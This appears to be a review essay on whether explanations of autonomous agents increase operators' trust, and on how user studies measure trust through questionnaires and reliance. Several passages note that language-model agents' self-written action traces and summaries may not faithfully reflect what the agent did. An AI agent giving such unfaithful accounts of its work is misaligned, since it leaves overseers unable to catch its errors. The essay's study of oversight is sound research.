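# Whether explanations of autonomous agents increase operators' trust, and how user studies measure it

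## Why operators are given explanations, and how a trust study is built

An autonomous agent is a system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal without step-by-step commands. Examples include robots that carry supplies for soldiers, uncrewed aircraft, programs that play strategy games, and software agents that book tickets or write code. Most work under an operator, a person who supervises the agent and can accept, correct or override what it does. The operator sees the agent's actions but rarely the reasons for them, so designers often add an explanation, which is information on why the agent acts, or will act, as it does. They commonly do this to increase trust, the operator's attitude that the agent will do its job in a situation with risk. Researchers in computer science and in human factors (the study of how people work with machines) have spent more than two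 decades testing whether explanations increase trust and debating whether more trust is desirable.

### A scout robot and its messages

*Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016) paired people with a simulated scout robot to search eight buildings in a foreign town. The robot scans each building first, using a camera that can spot gunmen, a microphone, and a sensor for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It then declares the building safe or dangerous, and the human teammate decides whether to put on protective gear before going in. Putting the gear on and taking it off each take about 30 seconds. If the teammate enters a dangerous building without it, they are fatally injured and the team must restart the search of the whole town. These penalties give the teammate a reason to heed the robot instead of wearing the gear in every building.

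One version of the robot is always right. Another has a faulty camera and sometimes misses gunmen, so about one in six of its declarations is wrong, and each time the mistake is to call a dangerous building safe.

Both versions choose what to declare using a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard mathematical model for acting on incomplete information. The robot computes how likely a threat is from sensor readings that depend only probabilistically on what is in the building. For each possible declaration, it then works out the likely effects on the teammate's health and the time spent, weights these by importance, and picks the declaration with the highest expected value. Because each part of this calculation is a separate quantity, Wang and her co-workers could write sentence templates that turn any of them into a message.

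| Part of the model | What it holds | Message to the teammate |
|---|---|---|
| Action | The declaration chosen | "I think the doctor's office is safe." |
| Belief about the state of the world | How probable a threat is | "I am 67% confident about this assessment." |
| Transition probabilities | What is likely to follow from a choice | A 33% chance of injury for anyone who enters without gear |
| Observations | What the sensors picked up | "My sensors have detected traces of dangerous chemicals." |
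| Observation function | How often a sensor errs | The image processing misses armed gunmen 30% of the time |
| Reward | What the robot is trying to achieve, and at what cost | Entering without gear is dangerous, though the gear slows the teammate down a little |

The first row gives only the action, so by the definition above it is not an explanation. The other five are explanations, and they differ in what an operator can do with them. Suppose the camera shows no gunmen while the microphone picks up a hostile conversation. The conflict lowers the robot's confidence, and a teammate who sees only the confidence score can adopt a rule of thumb, such as ignoring any verdict below 75%. A teammate who sees the sensor readings can work out that the camera is broken. Either explanation may be enough for the teammate to survive the mission, but the sensor readings also show what needs repair.

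### What else an explanation can contain

The scout robot is easy to explain because its beliefs and goals are stored as separate numbers. Many agents have no such readable parts. A reinforcement-learning agent learns by trial and reward which action to take in each situation, and its policy (the rule that maps situations to actions) is often stored in a large neural network, so someone has to construct the explanation. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) reviews more than 250 papers that attempt this and sorts them by whether they explain the agent's whole policy, a particular sequence of actions, or a single action in a given situation.

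An explanation of a single action may highlight the image regions that most influenced the choice (a saliency map), state a cause, or contrast the action with another the agent could have taken. A counterfactual explanation identifies what would have had to be different about the situation for the agent to act otherwise. An explanation of a whole policy may show what the agent does in a selection of typical or critical situations, to give the operator an idea of how the agent usually behaves. Another approach is to train a simpler model, such as a decision tree, to imitate the agent, and then show people that model.

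With that last approach, an explanation may not be faithful, meaning that it may not describe what actually produced the agent's behaviour. This problem recurs in many of the studies. The scout robot's messages are faithful because they are drawn directly from the quantities that determined its declaration. But a decision tree that imitates a neural network most of the time may give a clear and sensible reason that played no part in the network's choice. Operators cannot easily tell faithful explanations from unfaithful ones, and a trust questionnaire won't reveal the difference.

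Software agents that run on language models usually come with an action trace, a record of the agent's work that the user can look through. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, list its usual contents: an overview of planned steps, descriptions of each action and the motive for it, summaries of groups of actions, citations and browser screenshots. The language model itself writes much of this, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues caution that such text may not be faithful to the underlying process. A screenshot is a different kind of evidence from a sentence about what the agent meant to do, though the two often appear side by side. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) studies the agent's own summary, examining first what it contains and then what readers do with it.

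### The three levels of the SAT model

Human-factors researchers tend to use the term "transparency" where computer scientists use "explanation". They apply it to displays that show an agent's goals, reasoning or expected outcomes. The most common way to classify these displays is the SAT model, which Chen, Procci and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (2014). They adapted it from an older account in which people keep track of a changing situation by perceiving its elements, understanding what these mean together and predicting what comes next.

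Level 1 covers the agent's current state, goals and proposed actions. On a map, a dashed line might mark the route an uncrewed vehicle intends to take, and turn solid once the operator confirms it. Level 2 covers the agent's reasoning, including the constraints it took into account. In one design that Chen and her co-workers describe, vehicles appear as icons that are larger if they can reach the target sooner, and each icon's opacity shows how well the vehicle suits the task. The operator can then see that the agent passed over the nearest vehicle because that vehicle lacked the right equipment. Level 3 covers projected outcomes, such as the predicted result of a plan, its chance of success and the uncertainty of that estimate. The scout robot's bare declaration belongs to level 1, its sensor readings to level 2 and its estimate of the risk of injury to level 3.

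An interface can skip a level. An operator who has only seconds to decide may do well with the proposed action and its likely outcome, without the reasoning in between. Extra information takes time to read, so Chen and colleagues expected workload to rise with transparency unless the display integrated some of the information for the operator.

### The chain from explanation to caught errors

The best-known statement of the hope that explanations will help operators comes from DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, which ran a programme on explainable AI from 2017 to 2021. According to DARPA's own description of the programme, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, users should be able to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" their artificial partners. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, a 2019 account by Gunning and Aha, gives the psychological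 model behind this aim: an explanation informs the user's mental model of the system, which affects both task performance and trust. For military operators, Chen and her co-workers proposed that transparency leads to well-matched trust, which leads to sound decisions about using the agent and then to better performance. Together, these accounts base the case for giving operators explanations on four premises.

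1. Explanations improve the operator's understanding of the agent.
2. Better understanding makes the operator's trust match the agent's reliability.
3. Trust that matches reliability leads the operator to rely on the agent when it is right, and not when it is wrong.
4. Right reliance catches the agent's errors.

Reliability here means how often the agent is right, overall or in a given kind of case. Reliance means acting on the agent's output or leaving the agent to act, whatever the operator's attitude toward the agent. Researchers call trust calibrated when it is high where the agent is reliable and low where it is not. An operator over-relies by accepting the agent's output when it is wrong, and under-relies by rejecting it when it is right.

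Each premise can fail while the others hold. People may feel that they understand an agent without being able to predict it, or distrust it and use it anyway because they are busy. Even the fourth premise, which looks almost true by definition, can fail. The table of outcomes in Chen and colleagues includes an operator who overrides a faulty agent and makes another mistake. Rejecting a wrong answer yields the right one when the only choices are gear or no gear, but an operator who rejects a faulty flight plan or spreadsheet may replace it with another faulty one.

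The words "overall or in a given kind of case" also obscure a difficulty for the third premise. Suppose a teammate knows that the faulty scout robot is right five times in six, and follows it five times in six, at random. The teammate then decides correctly with probability (5/6 × 5/6) + (1/6 × 1/6) = 26/36, or about 72%, compared with 83% for following the robot every time. Trust that matches the robot's overall accuracy therefore doesn't help the teammate identify the wrong declarations, and following the robot only that often leads to more wrong decisions. The teammate needs information that distinguishes one building from the next, such as a low confidence figure or a microphone reading that contradicts the camera.

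An explanation may also change what people do without changing how much they trust the robot. A teammate who reads that the microphone picked up hostile voices can put the gear on for that reason alone, with the same opinion of the robot as before. If so, a study could find fewer accidents and no change in trust, or a change in trust that resulted from the accidents avoided.

### Raising trust and making it accurate

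Much writing on the subject does not distinguish between raising trust and matching it to the agent's reliability. A company that wants people to adopt its product may want explanations to raise trust. A commander whose soldiers depend on a faulty camera should want them to lower it, at least for the cases the camera gets wrong. Chen and colleagues said explicitly that they did not expect trust to rise with transparency, since an operator who learns that an agent is unreliable ought to trust it less. Wang and her co-workers wanted their explanations to show people when to trust the weaker robot and when not to, and they saw the rise in reported trust in that robot as a possible problem.

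Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, use two terms for the same divide. "Trust enforcement" tries to produce trust by presenting selected information, while "trust empowerment" gives people all the relevant information and lets them decide whether to trust the system. If explanations raise the average trust score in an experiment, they succeed under the first aim, but whether they succeed under the second depends on how good the agent was and whether trust rose where it was warranted.

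### The skeleton of a trust experiment

Most of the experiments share a plan, which the scout-robot study follows closely. The researchers first build an agent whose reliability they control, so that they can check whether people's trust matches it. They then randomly assign people to versions of the agent that differ in their explanations, with at least one comparison group that sees the same agent without an explanation. Random assignment should even out differences in temperament or gaming experience between the groups. Wang and colleagues crossed two levels of ability (always right, faulty camera) with three kinds of message (confidence, sensor readings, no explanation), which made six robots. They recruited 160 people online and dropped 20 with incomplete data, leaving 18 to 31 participants per robot.

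The study then needs a task in which the agent makes some mistakes and the participant has something to lose. In the scout study, each person ran three missions with the same robot and found out on entering a building whether the robot's declaration had been right. The design includes this feedback because participants could otherwise judge the robot only by its own statements.

Last come the measures, and a careful study takes several:

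- reported trust, meaning trust as given in answers to a questionnaire (here on a scale from 1 to 7);
- reliance, here the share of decisions in which the participant followed the robot;
- understanding, here the participant's agreement with items such as "I understand the robot's decision-making process";
- performance, here the share of correct decisions and of missions completed.

None of these measures can replace the others. Always following the robot is perfect behaviour with the reliable version but dangerous with the faulty one. The item on understanding measures whether people feel they understand, and the researchers conceded that it doesn't show whether they actually do.

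Some studies instead have every participant use every version in shuffled order, which requires fewer people but lets experience with one version affect responses to the next. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) describes such a study with a robotic mule that carries a squad's supplies. Its display started at SAT level 1 and, from one condition to the next, added reasoning, then projections, then uncertainty, so the study compared amounts of explanation and had no condition without one. *HANSEL* (2026), a study of an interface for checking what web agents report, had 14 people use both the new interface and a plain one, each of which showed a trace of the agent's steps. A null result from that kind of comparison would mean that the extra evidence added little to the trace, but would not show how much the trace itself helped.

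Gunning and Aha list four conditions in DARPA's evaluation plan: a system with its explanations, the same system without them, the same system with partial explanations, and a separate state-of-the-art system that cannot explain itself. The plan includes the separate system because making a model explainable can change how well it performs. An operator may be better off with a more accurate agent that explains nothing, and comparing versions of the same system cannot show that.

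### Judging a single case and supervising over time

DARPA's programme covered two different jobs. In one, an intelligence analyst receives recommendations from an algorithm and decides which to pursue. In the other, an operator sends autonomous systems on a series of missions, reviews their behaviour afterwards and decides what to delegate next. The analyst considers one case at a time and accepts or rejects each recommendation. The operator has to predict how the agent will behave in situations that haven't come up yet, and during a mission the agent carries on unless somebody intervenes.

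Supervision therefore leaves more room for mistakes of omission. An adviser's bad recommendation misleads people who follow it, but a supervisor can miss a problem by not looking, because no alarm sounded. The scout robot study falls between the two. The robot moves through a town and pursues goals, but its teammate makes a series of separate yes-or-no choices, each prompted by a message. In that respect, the study resembles an experiment on one-off advice more than its military setting suggests. Findings from such designs may also apply to continuing supervision, but this needs to be tested separately.

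The gap has grown wider with software agents. Operators now include people who oversee these agents on day-long tasks, and the agents keep changing. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in November 2026 that public models' capabilities relevant to AI research and development were improving fast and becoming harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). The system that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues studied lets users edit the plan before it starts, take over the browser at any point and approve consequential actions. But these controls depend on the user noticing that something is wrong. If the agent picks museum tickets for the wrong day, the user gets no alert, and after returning from other work has to find the error in the trace before deciding whether to override the agent.

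## How trust is measured: questionnaires and behaviour

Researchers measure trust by asking people about it, by watching what they do with an agent, or both, as in the scout-robot study. The two methods often give different results, partly because each has its own errors and partly because they measure different things.

### Trust as an attitude, reliance as an act

According to *Trust Us*, a paper on appropriate trust in AI, researchers most often take their definition of trust from one of two works. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), defined it as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) defined it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions while expecting that party to do something important, whether or not one can monitor or control them.

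Mayer and colleagues thought that trust rested on three judgements about the other party: ability, benevolence and integrity. A scout robot has ability if its sensors find the gunmen, and something like integrity if it reports what the sensors found. Benevolence is harder to apply to a machine. Lee and See therefore proposed different grounds for trusting automation: its performance (what it does), its process (how it works) and its purpose (why somebody built it). Explanations mostly supply information about process, so they could change people's trust in an agent even when its track record is already known.

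*Trust Us* connects the two definitions through risk. A person weighs their attitude against the risk they perceive, and this determines how willing they are to be vulnerable. For example, a soldier whose opinion of the robot stays the same might enter a building without protective gear in a training exercise but wear the gear in a real town.

A person who intends to rely on an agent may still not do so. Lee and See placed trust in a sequence that runs from beliefs to attitudes to intentions to behaviour, and they listed several things that can intervene before behaviour, including workload, self-confidence and lack of time to engage the automation. A dispatcher who oversees eight delivery drones may think poorly of their route planner but accept every route it proposes, because checking one means neglecting the other seven drones. A bomb-disposal expert may think highly of a robot's classifier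 but still inspect each device himself, because he is quick and sure of his own judgement. A study that recorded only their behaviour would wrongly rank the dispatcher's trust above the expert's.

Vereschak, Bailly and Caramiaux (2021), in *How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, examined 83 papers on experiments in which a person made the final decision with a system's help. They identified vulnerability, positive expectations and attitude as the essential elements of trust, and found that researchers often left at least one out of their experiments, so some experiments may have measured something other than trust. The survey's *Supplementary Materials* list only nine papers that used Lee and See's definition and five that used Mayer's. Vereschak and her co-authors advise researchers to give participants something to lose and enough time with the system for trust to develop.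 Participants in the scout-robot study risked having to restart the search, which is a real loss but a small one compared with an injury.

### The main questionnaires

Jian, Bisantz and Drury published the most widely used trust questionnaire in 2000. It has twelve statements about "the system", which people rate from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Seven are favourable, such as "I am confident in the system", and five are unfavourable, such as "The system is deceptive". Jian and colleagues intended researchers to reverse the scores on the unfavourable statements, so that a 7 becomes a 1, and then combine all twelve into a single trust score. *Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’?* (Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues, 2019) found at least 100 reports that had used the scale unaltered.

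Many papers call this the Trust in Automation scale, a name easily confused with Körber's Trust in Automation questionnaire (2018). Körber's questionnaire has several subscales, and researchers tend to pick from them and change the wording. *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026), a user study of explanations, adapted ten statements on familiarity, predictability, propensity to trust and confidence. One reads, "I usually tend to trust automated systems." This describes the person more than the system, so an explanation should hardly affect the answer. Another reads, "Explanations make it easier to decide when to trust or not trust the system." Participants who saw no explanations cannot sensibly answer it, and those who did are rating how useful they found the explanations.

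In 2013, Merritt and colleagues wrote a separate six-item scale to measure people's general tendency to trust machines, with statements such as "My tendency to trust machines is high". Researchers usually give it before the experiment to check whether one group has more people who already tend to trust machines.

Hoffman and colleagues designed a questionnaire for explainable AI. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) reproduces its eight items with small changes. They cover confidence, predictability, reliability, safety, speed, wariness, whether the system outperforms a novice, and whether the person likes using it for decisions. Because the items measure such different things, an explanation that takes ten seconds to load could lower the total score by lowering the speed rating, even if the person's view of the agent's accuracy stays the same.

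The shortest measure is a single rating. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), 75 people did 40 trials of a memory task with an automated adviser and marked their trust on a sliding scale after each one. Answering a twelve-statement questionnaire after every trial would distract participants from the task, so a single rating may be the only practical way to follow trust from moment to moment. However, each participant decides what "trust" means, and researchers cannot check whether answers to related statements are consistent.

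Studies also differ in what they ask people to trust. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), which compares aids for judging whether an AI's answers are true, measures trust in the answers separately from trust in the supporting information. *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) rewords Jian-type items so that participants rate only the explanation, as in "This explanation is misleading." The distinction matters because a good explanation can reveal that an agent is unreliable. For example, a teammate who trusts the scout robot's microphone reading may therefore stop trusting its verdict that the building is safe. A study that measures only trust in explanations provides little evidence about trust in the agent.

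### One scale or two

Jian and colleagues treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one scale because of how people rated words. When asked how closely various words related to "trust" and to "distrust", people gave almost perfectly opposed ratings, with correlations of about −0.95. But this finding is about the meanings of words, and people who agree that "deceptive" is the opposite of "trustworthy" can still both trust and distrust the same agent. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who rightly trusts a chatbot to write poems and rightly distrusts its scientific references. The HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation* (2025), a George Mason University review of the scale, also notes that Jian and colleagues tested words, never reported how they turned these into statements, and may not have tested the statements at all.

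Scharowski and colleagues tested them on 1,485 US residents. Each person watched two videos, one of a chatbot and one of an automated car, with the AI performing well in one and badly in the other. The bad chatbot gave answers such as that the sky is brown, and the bad car seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian. The researchers then used confirmatory factor analysis, which checks whether the correlations among people's answers fit a proposed number of underlying attitudes. A single attitude fitted poorly, with an RMSEA (a standard index of misfit) of 0.157 against a target of below 0.06. Two attitudes, trust and distrust, fitted better and passed on two other indices, but the RMSEA was still too high at 0.103. People's trust and distrust scores had a strong negative correlation of −0.70, well short of the −1 that would mean they were perfect opposites.

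Wright, Fiore and colleagues, at the US Army Research Laboratory and the University of Central Florida, again found two related factors. Their paper, *Re-examining the Trust in Autonomy (TIA) Scale as Trust and Distrust Factors* (2024), analysed 503 completed questionnaires from six studies in which people worked with an agent to find targets and supervised a vehicle. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports four validation studies and also finds two related factors.

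This agreement is less conclusive than it looks, because all the distrust items are negative statements and all the trust items are positive. People sometimes skim or misread negative statements, and that alone can make their answers to them cluster together. Scharowski and colleagues and *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* both acknowledge this possibility but draw different conclusions. Scharowski and colleagues tell researchers to average the five distrust items and the seven trust items separately and never to merge them, while *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* accepts the twelve-item average as a sound measure of trust. Wright and colleagues recommend separate scores and would also reword or drop the last item, which concerns familiarity with the system and fits poorly with the others. Reporting two averages seems safer, since it takes no extra effort and anyone who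 prefers a single score can still calculate it.

Wright and colleagues also showed how the choice between a single trust score and separate scores for trust and distrust affects a transparency experiment. Twenty people classified possible threats with the help of an agent under four conditions. The agent hid its reasoning, showed it, showed it along with what it had inferred from the person's input, or left gaps in it for the person to fill. With a single score, trust was significantly lower when people had to fill the gaps than in either of the other two conditions that showed reasoning. With separate scores, the fall in trust from the third condition to the fourth was only marginally significant, and distrust did not change reliably. Some loss of significance is unsurprising with twenty people, because splitting a scale leaves fewer items in each average. Under both methods, showing the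 reasoning instead of hiding it made no significant difference.

### How much the validation covers

A questionnaire can pass a validation test and still not be sensitive enough for research on explanations. In Scharowski and colleagues' validation study, average trust was 4.57 for a chatbot that got basic facts right and 2.00 for one that made errors such as saying the sky is brown. Any reasonable questionnaire should detect a difference that obvious. In Wright and colleagues' experiment, showing the agent's reasoning moved average trust from 4.67 to 4.97. The gap in the validation study was more than eight times as large. The settings differ too much for a strict comparison, but the validation studies do not establish that the questionnaire can detect effects of the size that explanations may have.

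The studies in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* have a similar limit. In the first two, with 270 people each, participants read a short description of an AI system, such as a self-driving car or an assistant for choosing a phone plan. The system performed well or badly, or acted with high or low integrity. Participants reported more trust in the better systems, and their trust scores predicted whether they said they would use the system. Together with the other variables, the scores accounted for more than 70% of the variation in those intentions. But participants never used the systems, and they rated similar statements about trust and intention in the same sitting, which probably strengthens the link. The researchers call for tests against actual behaviour.

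They also used these data to build a three-item version of the scale for studies that need to measure trust often. It covers only how confident people are in the system, how reliable they find it and how far they can trust it. In two further studies, with 182 and 180 people, it performed about as well as the full scale. All three items come from the seven favourable ones, so researchers who want to measure distrust separately cannot do so with the short version.

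The HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025) entry rates Körber's questionnaire at 62% against a checklist for sound scale development. Körber defined trust as an attitude of willingness to be vulnerable to an automated system's actions, but the reviewers judged that the final items do not capture this.

Scores may also be too high. Gutzwiller and colleagues found that the original Jian scale skews towards positive ratings. One known cause of such bias is acquiescence, the habit of agreeing with any statement. Suppose somebody answers 5, mild agreement, to every item on a seven-point questionnaire. On the Jian scale, the five unfavourable items are reverse-scored as 3s, and the average is (7 × 5 + 5 × 3) / 12, or about 4.2, slightly above the midpoint of 4. Hoffman and colleagues' original scale has seven favourable items and one unfavourable, so the same person would score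 (7 × 5 + 3) / 8, or about 4.8. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* reverses three of the favourable items, which leaves four of each kind and brings the score to exactly 4. It also shuffles the items, whereas the Jian scale puts its five unfavourable items first.

This kind of upward bias affects both groups in a randomised experiment, so it should not by itself create a difference between people who saw explanations and people who did not. But it can hide a difference if scores are near the top of the scale. It is a bigger problem when researchers want to know whether people trust the agent more than its reliability justifies, because an average of 5 out of 7 then has no clear meaning.

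Trust scores also depend on what participants do during the study. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, had people review a simulated system that detects objects in images. Those who corrected the position of the system's boxes reported less trust, and thought the system less accurate, than those who only marked its classifications right or wrong, although its true accuracy was constant. The effect did not appear when people adjusted lists of words that identify a text's topic, a task where the right answer is partly a matter of opinion. An explanation that prompts operators to make more corrections could therefore lower their reported trust even though it helps them.

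### Compliance, switching, takeover and monitoring

Behavioural measures avoid the wording problems of questionnaires, but researchers must infer why people acted as they did. The simplest measure is compliance, the share of decisions in which a person does what the agent advises. It includes decisions the person would have made without advice. For example, a teammate who puts on protective gear before entering every building will comply with every warning from the scout robot, but would also have complied with random warnings.

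To remove such cases, researchers ask for a decision before the advice and again after it, then count how often people who disagreed with the agent switched to its answer. Committing to an answer first may make people think harder about the advice or cling to their own view. Operators in the field seldom record a decision before seeing the agent's.

Researchers can count how often operators take over from an autonomous agent by stopping it and doing the job manually. Few takeovers may mean that the operator trusts the agent, or that they have not noticed anything wrong. Lee and See describe the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned. The crew never intervened, so the takeover count would have been zero, the same as on a ship whose navigation was working.

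Time spent monitoring the agent gives an earlier signal than takeovers, because a worried person can watch more closely without taking over. Researchers can record pilots' gaze directly, and in chat software they can look for signs of checking in the conversation. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, used a language model to classify users' replies in 489,283 exchanges with chatbots. Among replies to a claim or recommendation the user could have checked, 28.7% asked for support or disputed the answer. They counted the rest as accepting, including replies from anyone who silently looked the matter up elsewhere, because the logs do not record clicks on sources or independent browsing. They therefore describe their categories as visible acts and make no claim about private trust.

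### How long people leave a robot alone

A dual-task experiment indirectly measures how closely participants monitor an agent. Researchers give participants a second task that competes for their attention, and treat good performance on it as a sign that they are leaving the agent alone. Rosenthal and Carter (2020) used this method in *Impact of Explanation on Trust of a Novel Mobile Robot* to test whether an explanation affects trust. They drew on neglect tolerance, which concerns how well a robot keeps working while its supervisor attends to something else, and treated a supervisor's willingness to neglect the robot as a sign of trust.

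Sixty people each supervised a small toy robot as it drove across three maps, for about a minute on each. They sat next to the maps, which were about a metre wide and divided into squares. They had to press a button if the robot entered a forbidden type of square: water on a map of Egypt, comets on a map of space, or streets on a map of a city. At the same time, they played Snake, a game in which the player steers a growing chain towards food without hitting the walls or the chain itself, and they could not pause it. Everyone saw the maps in the same order. The robot made no error on one map, entered a forbidden square early in its path on another, and did so late on the third. The order of these conditions varied between participants.

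Half the participants heard only which map the robot would cross and when to press the button. The other half also heard a one-clause explanation, that the robot "is programmed to avoid" the squares in question. Rosenthal and Carter measured key presses, the time between presses and the number of times the snake died in 20-second windows around the moments when an early or late error could occur. They also timed how quickly participants reported errors, and gave them a questionnaire partly adapted from Jian and colleagues after each map.

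The explanation had no overall effect on the game measures, the speed of reporting or the trust ratings, but its effect on key presses and lost games depended on the map (p = 0.045 and 0.014, respectively). On the first two maps, people who had heard the explanation pressed more keys and lost fewer games than the others, and on the third the groups were about equal. Rosenthal and Carter concluded that the explanation offset the robot's novelty, and that the benefit faded once everyone had seen the robot work.

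The data support this only weakly. None of the direct comparisons between the two groups on a single map reached significance. The maps always came in the same order, so the third trial was always on the city map, and the fading could come from the map instead of from experience, as Rosenthal and Carter partly concede. Besides describing the robot, the explanation told people that entering the square was a mistake, while the other group could have thought they were just logging an event. After an error, only the people who had heard the explanation rated the statement that the robot was malfunctioning significantly higher than people did after an error-free run. That fits the possibility that the other group didn't see the event as a mistake, although such ratings were generally low even after errors.

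Robot errors slowed people's key presses in the game (p = 0.029), which Rosenthal and Carter interpret as a loss of trust. Some of the slowing may have occurred because participants had to reach for a separate button to report the error. Nearly everyone reported errors quickly and accurately, with or without the explanation, so any extra attention to the game seems to have had little effect on error reporting. The experiment cannot show whether the explanation would lead people to neglect a robot that fails more often.

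The paper's introduction states that the surveys showed no difference in trust when the robot made errors, but its results show that after an error people rated the robot as less dependable and less reliable, and trusted it less. The questionnaire did not detect the explanation's possible early effect on play. The experiment is therefore evidence that dual-task measures can respond to something that ratings miss, but it does not show that ratings are insensitive in general. *Trust in Autonomous Human–Robot Collaboration* (2026) claims more cautiously that questionnaires may miss changes during an interaction, and it interprets its ratings alongside behaviour.

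### Good and bad reliance as two fractions

None of these behavioural measures takes account of whether the agent was right. Following a correct warning and following a false one both count as compliance. Two fractions separate them, for tasks in which the person answers once before seeing the agent's answer and once after:

- **Relative AI reliance** covers the cases in which the person is wrong at first and the agent is right. It is the number of these cases in which the person switches to the agent's answer, divided by all of them.
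- **Relative self-reliance** covers the cases in which the person is right at first and the agent is wrong. It is the number of these cases in which the person holds firm, divided by all of them.

A perfect score is 1 on both measures. Someone who always follows the agent scores 1 on relative AI reliance and 0 on relative self-reliance, and someone who always ignores it scores the reverse. The fractions leave out cases in which the person and the agent agree from the start, because those cases do not show whether the person relied on the agent or on their own judgment.

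An invented example shows why both are necessary. Suppose a study has 60 disagreements between the person and the agent, and the agent is right in 40 of them and the person in 20.

| | Agent right (40 cases): person switches | Person right (20 cases): person holds firm | Correct in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 28 (70%) | 12 (60%) | 40 of 60 |
| With explanations | 34 (85%) | 8 (40%) | 42 of 60 |

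With explanations, people get two more cases right, but their resistance to bad advice falls from 60% to 40%. A study that reported only accuracy would show just the improvement. Accuracy rises because the agent is right in twice as many disagreements as the person, so people gain six correct answers where the agent is right and lose four where it is wrong. If the agent were right in 20 disagreements and the person in 40, the same percentages would give 38 correct answers without explanations and 33 with them. An explanation that appears helpful with a strong agent could therefore do harm when the agent meets conditions it handles badly, or when accepting a wrong answer is worse than rejecting a right one.

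*Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern in an experiment with 57 people who had some background in AI. Participants audited 20 alerts from a system that detects cyberattacks on drones. The system was right on 14 alerts and wrong on six. One group saw only its verdicts, another could explore explanations on a dashboard, and another could ask a chatbot that drew on the same explanations.

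| Average per person | Verdict only | Dashboard | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the system | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Switching to its answer after disagreeing | 0.31 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Relative AI reliance | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Relative self-reliance | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Correct decisions | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.71 |

People given either kind of explanation made better decisions, but they were also much less likely to resist the system's mistakes. Their accuracy was still close to what blind acceptance would have achieved. Accepting all 20 verdicts without reading anything would have been right 70% of the time, and people with the chatbot did about as well as that, while people with the dashboard did slightly better. The trust questionnaire did not capture the difference between the two interfaces. Average trust was 4.20 with the dashboard and 4.23 with the chatbot, but relative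 self-reliance was 0.29 with the dashboard and 0.11 with the chatbot.

These fractions rest on few decisions, because each person saw only six wrong verdicts and relative self-reliance counts only those on which the person's first answer was right. The reported significance tests compare all three groups at once, so they do not by themselves show that the chatbot was worse than the dashboard. A person who becomes more willing to accept advice will also score higher on relative AI reliance and lower on relative self-reliance, even without getting better or worse at telling good advice from bad. Some researchers therefore measure sensitivity (d-prime) and response bias (c) separately.

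Both fractions also require a first answer from the person and a known correct answer. An audit of 20 alerts can supply these. An operator who supervises a robot for an hour, or returns to a software agent's finished work, usually has no first answer to record, so researchers have to rely on takeovers, monitoring time and the number of errors the operator catches instead.

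## Whether explanations raise reported trust

It is reasonable to think that explanations make people report more trust in an agent. Lee and See counted knowledge of how a machine works among the grounds for trusting it, and an operator who gets no explanation can judge the machine by little besides its record. Surprise probably matters too. When an automated car brakes for no visible reason, its driver may suspect a fault, and a short message about an obstruction ahead can remove the suspicion. Several experiments have found that explanations increase reported trust. Wang and her co-workers found this with a faulty scout robot. Tatasciore and colleagues (2024) found that when automation was more transparent, people trusted it more, used it more accurately and felt less workload.

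Reviews also suggest that explanations can raise trust. Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024), in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI*, screened 778 articles and found ten that measured how explanations affect practising clinicians' trust. Five reported more trust, three found no effect, and in the other two the result depended on the explanation. These medical systems give one-off advice and do not act autonomously. The broadest evidence comes from a meta-analysis by Atf and Lewis, who statistically pooled the results of 90 studies selected from 1,305 database records. They found a correlation of 0.196 between explainability and trust, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.174 to 0.218, and little sign that small studies with disappointing results were missing from the literature.

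### The size and spread of the pooled correlation

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, so a correlation of 0.196 means that explainability accounts statistically for about 4% of the differences in trust. In an experiment with two groups of equal size, one with explanations and one without, the same correlation would put average trust 0.4 standard deviations higher in the group with explanations. A randomly chosen person from that group would report more trust than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if explanations made no difference.

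The meta-analysis calls this correlation moderate in its abstract but weak in its body. The correlation is weak on the scale given in the body, where 0.1 to 0.3 is weak and 0.3 to 0.5 is moderate.

The studies' results also vary more than chance would explain. Atf and Lewis report an I-squared of 78%, which means that roughly 78% of the variation reflects real differences between the studies rather than sampling error. Their tau-squared of 0.009 implies that the true correlation has a standard deviation of about 0.095 across settings, and so lies between about 0.01 and 0.37 in 95% of them. The narrow interval around 0.196 applies only to the average across settings. For one particular drone display, the link between explanations and trust could be anything from nonexistent to moderate.

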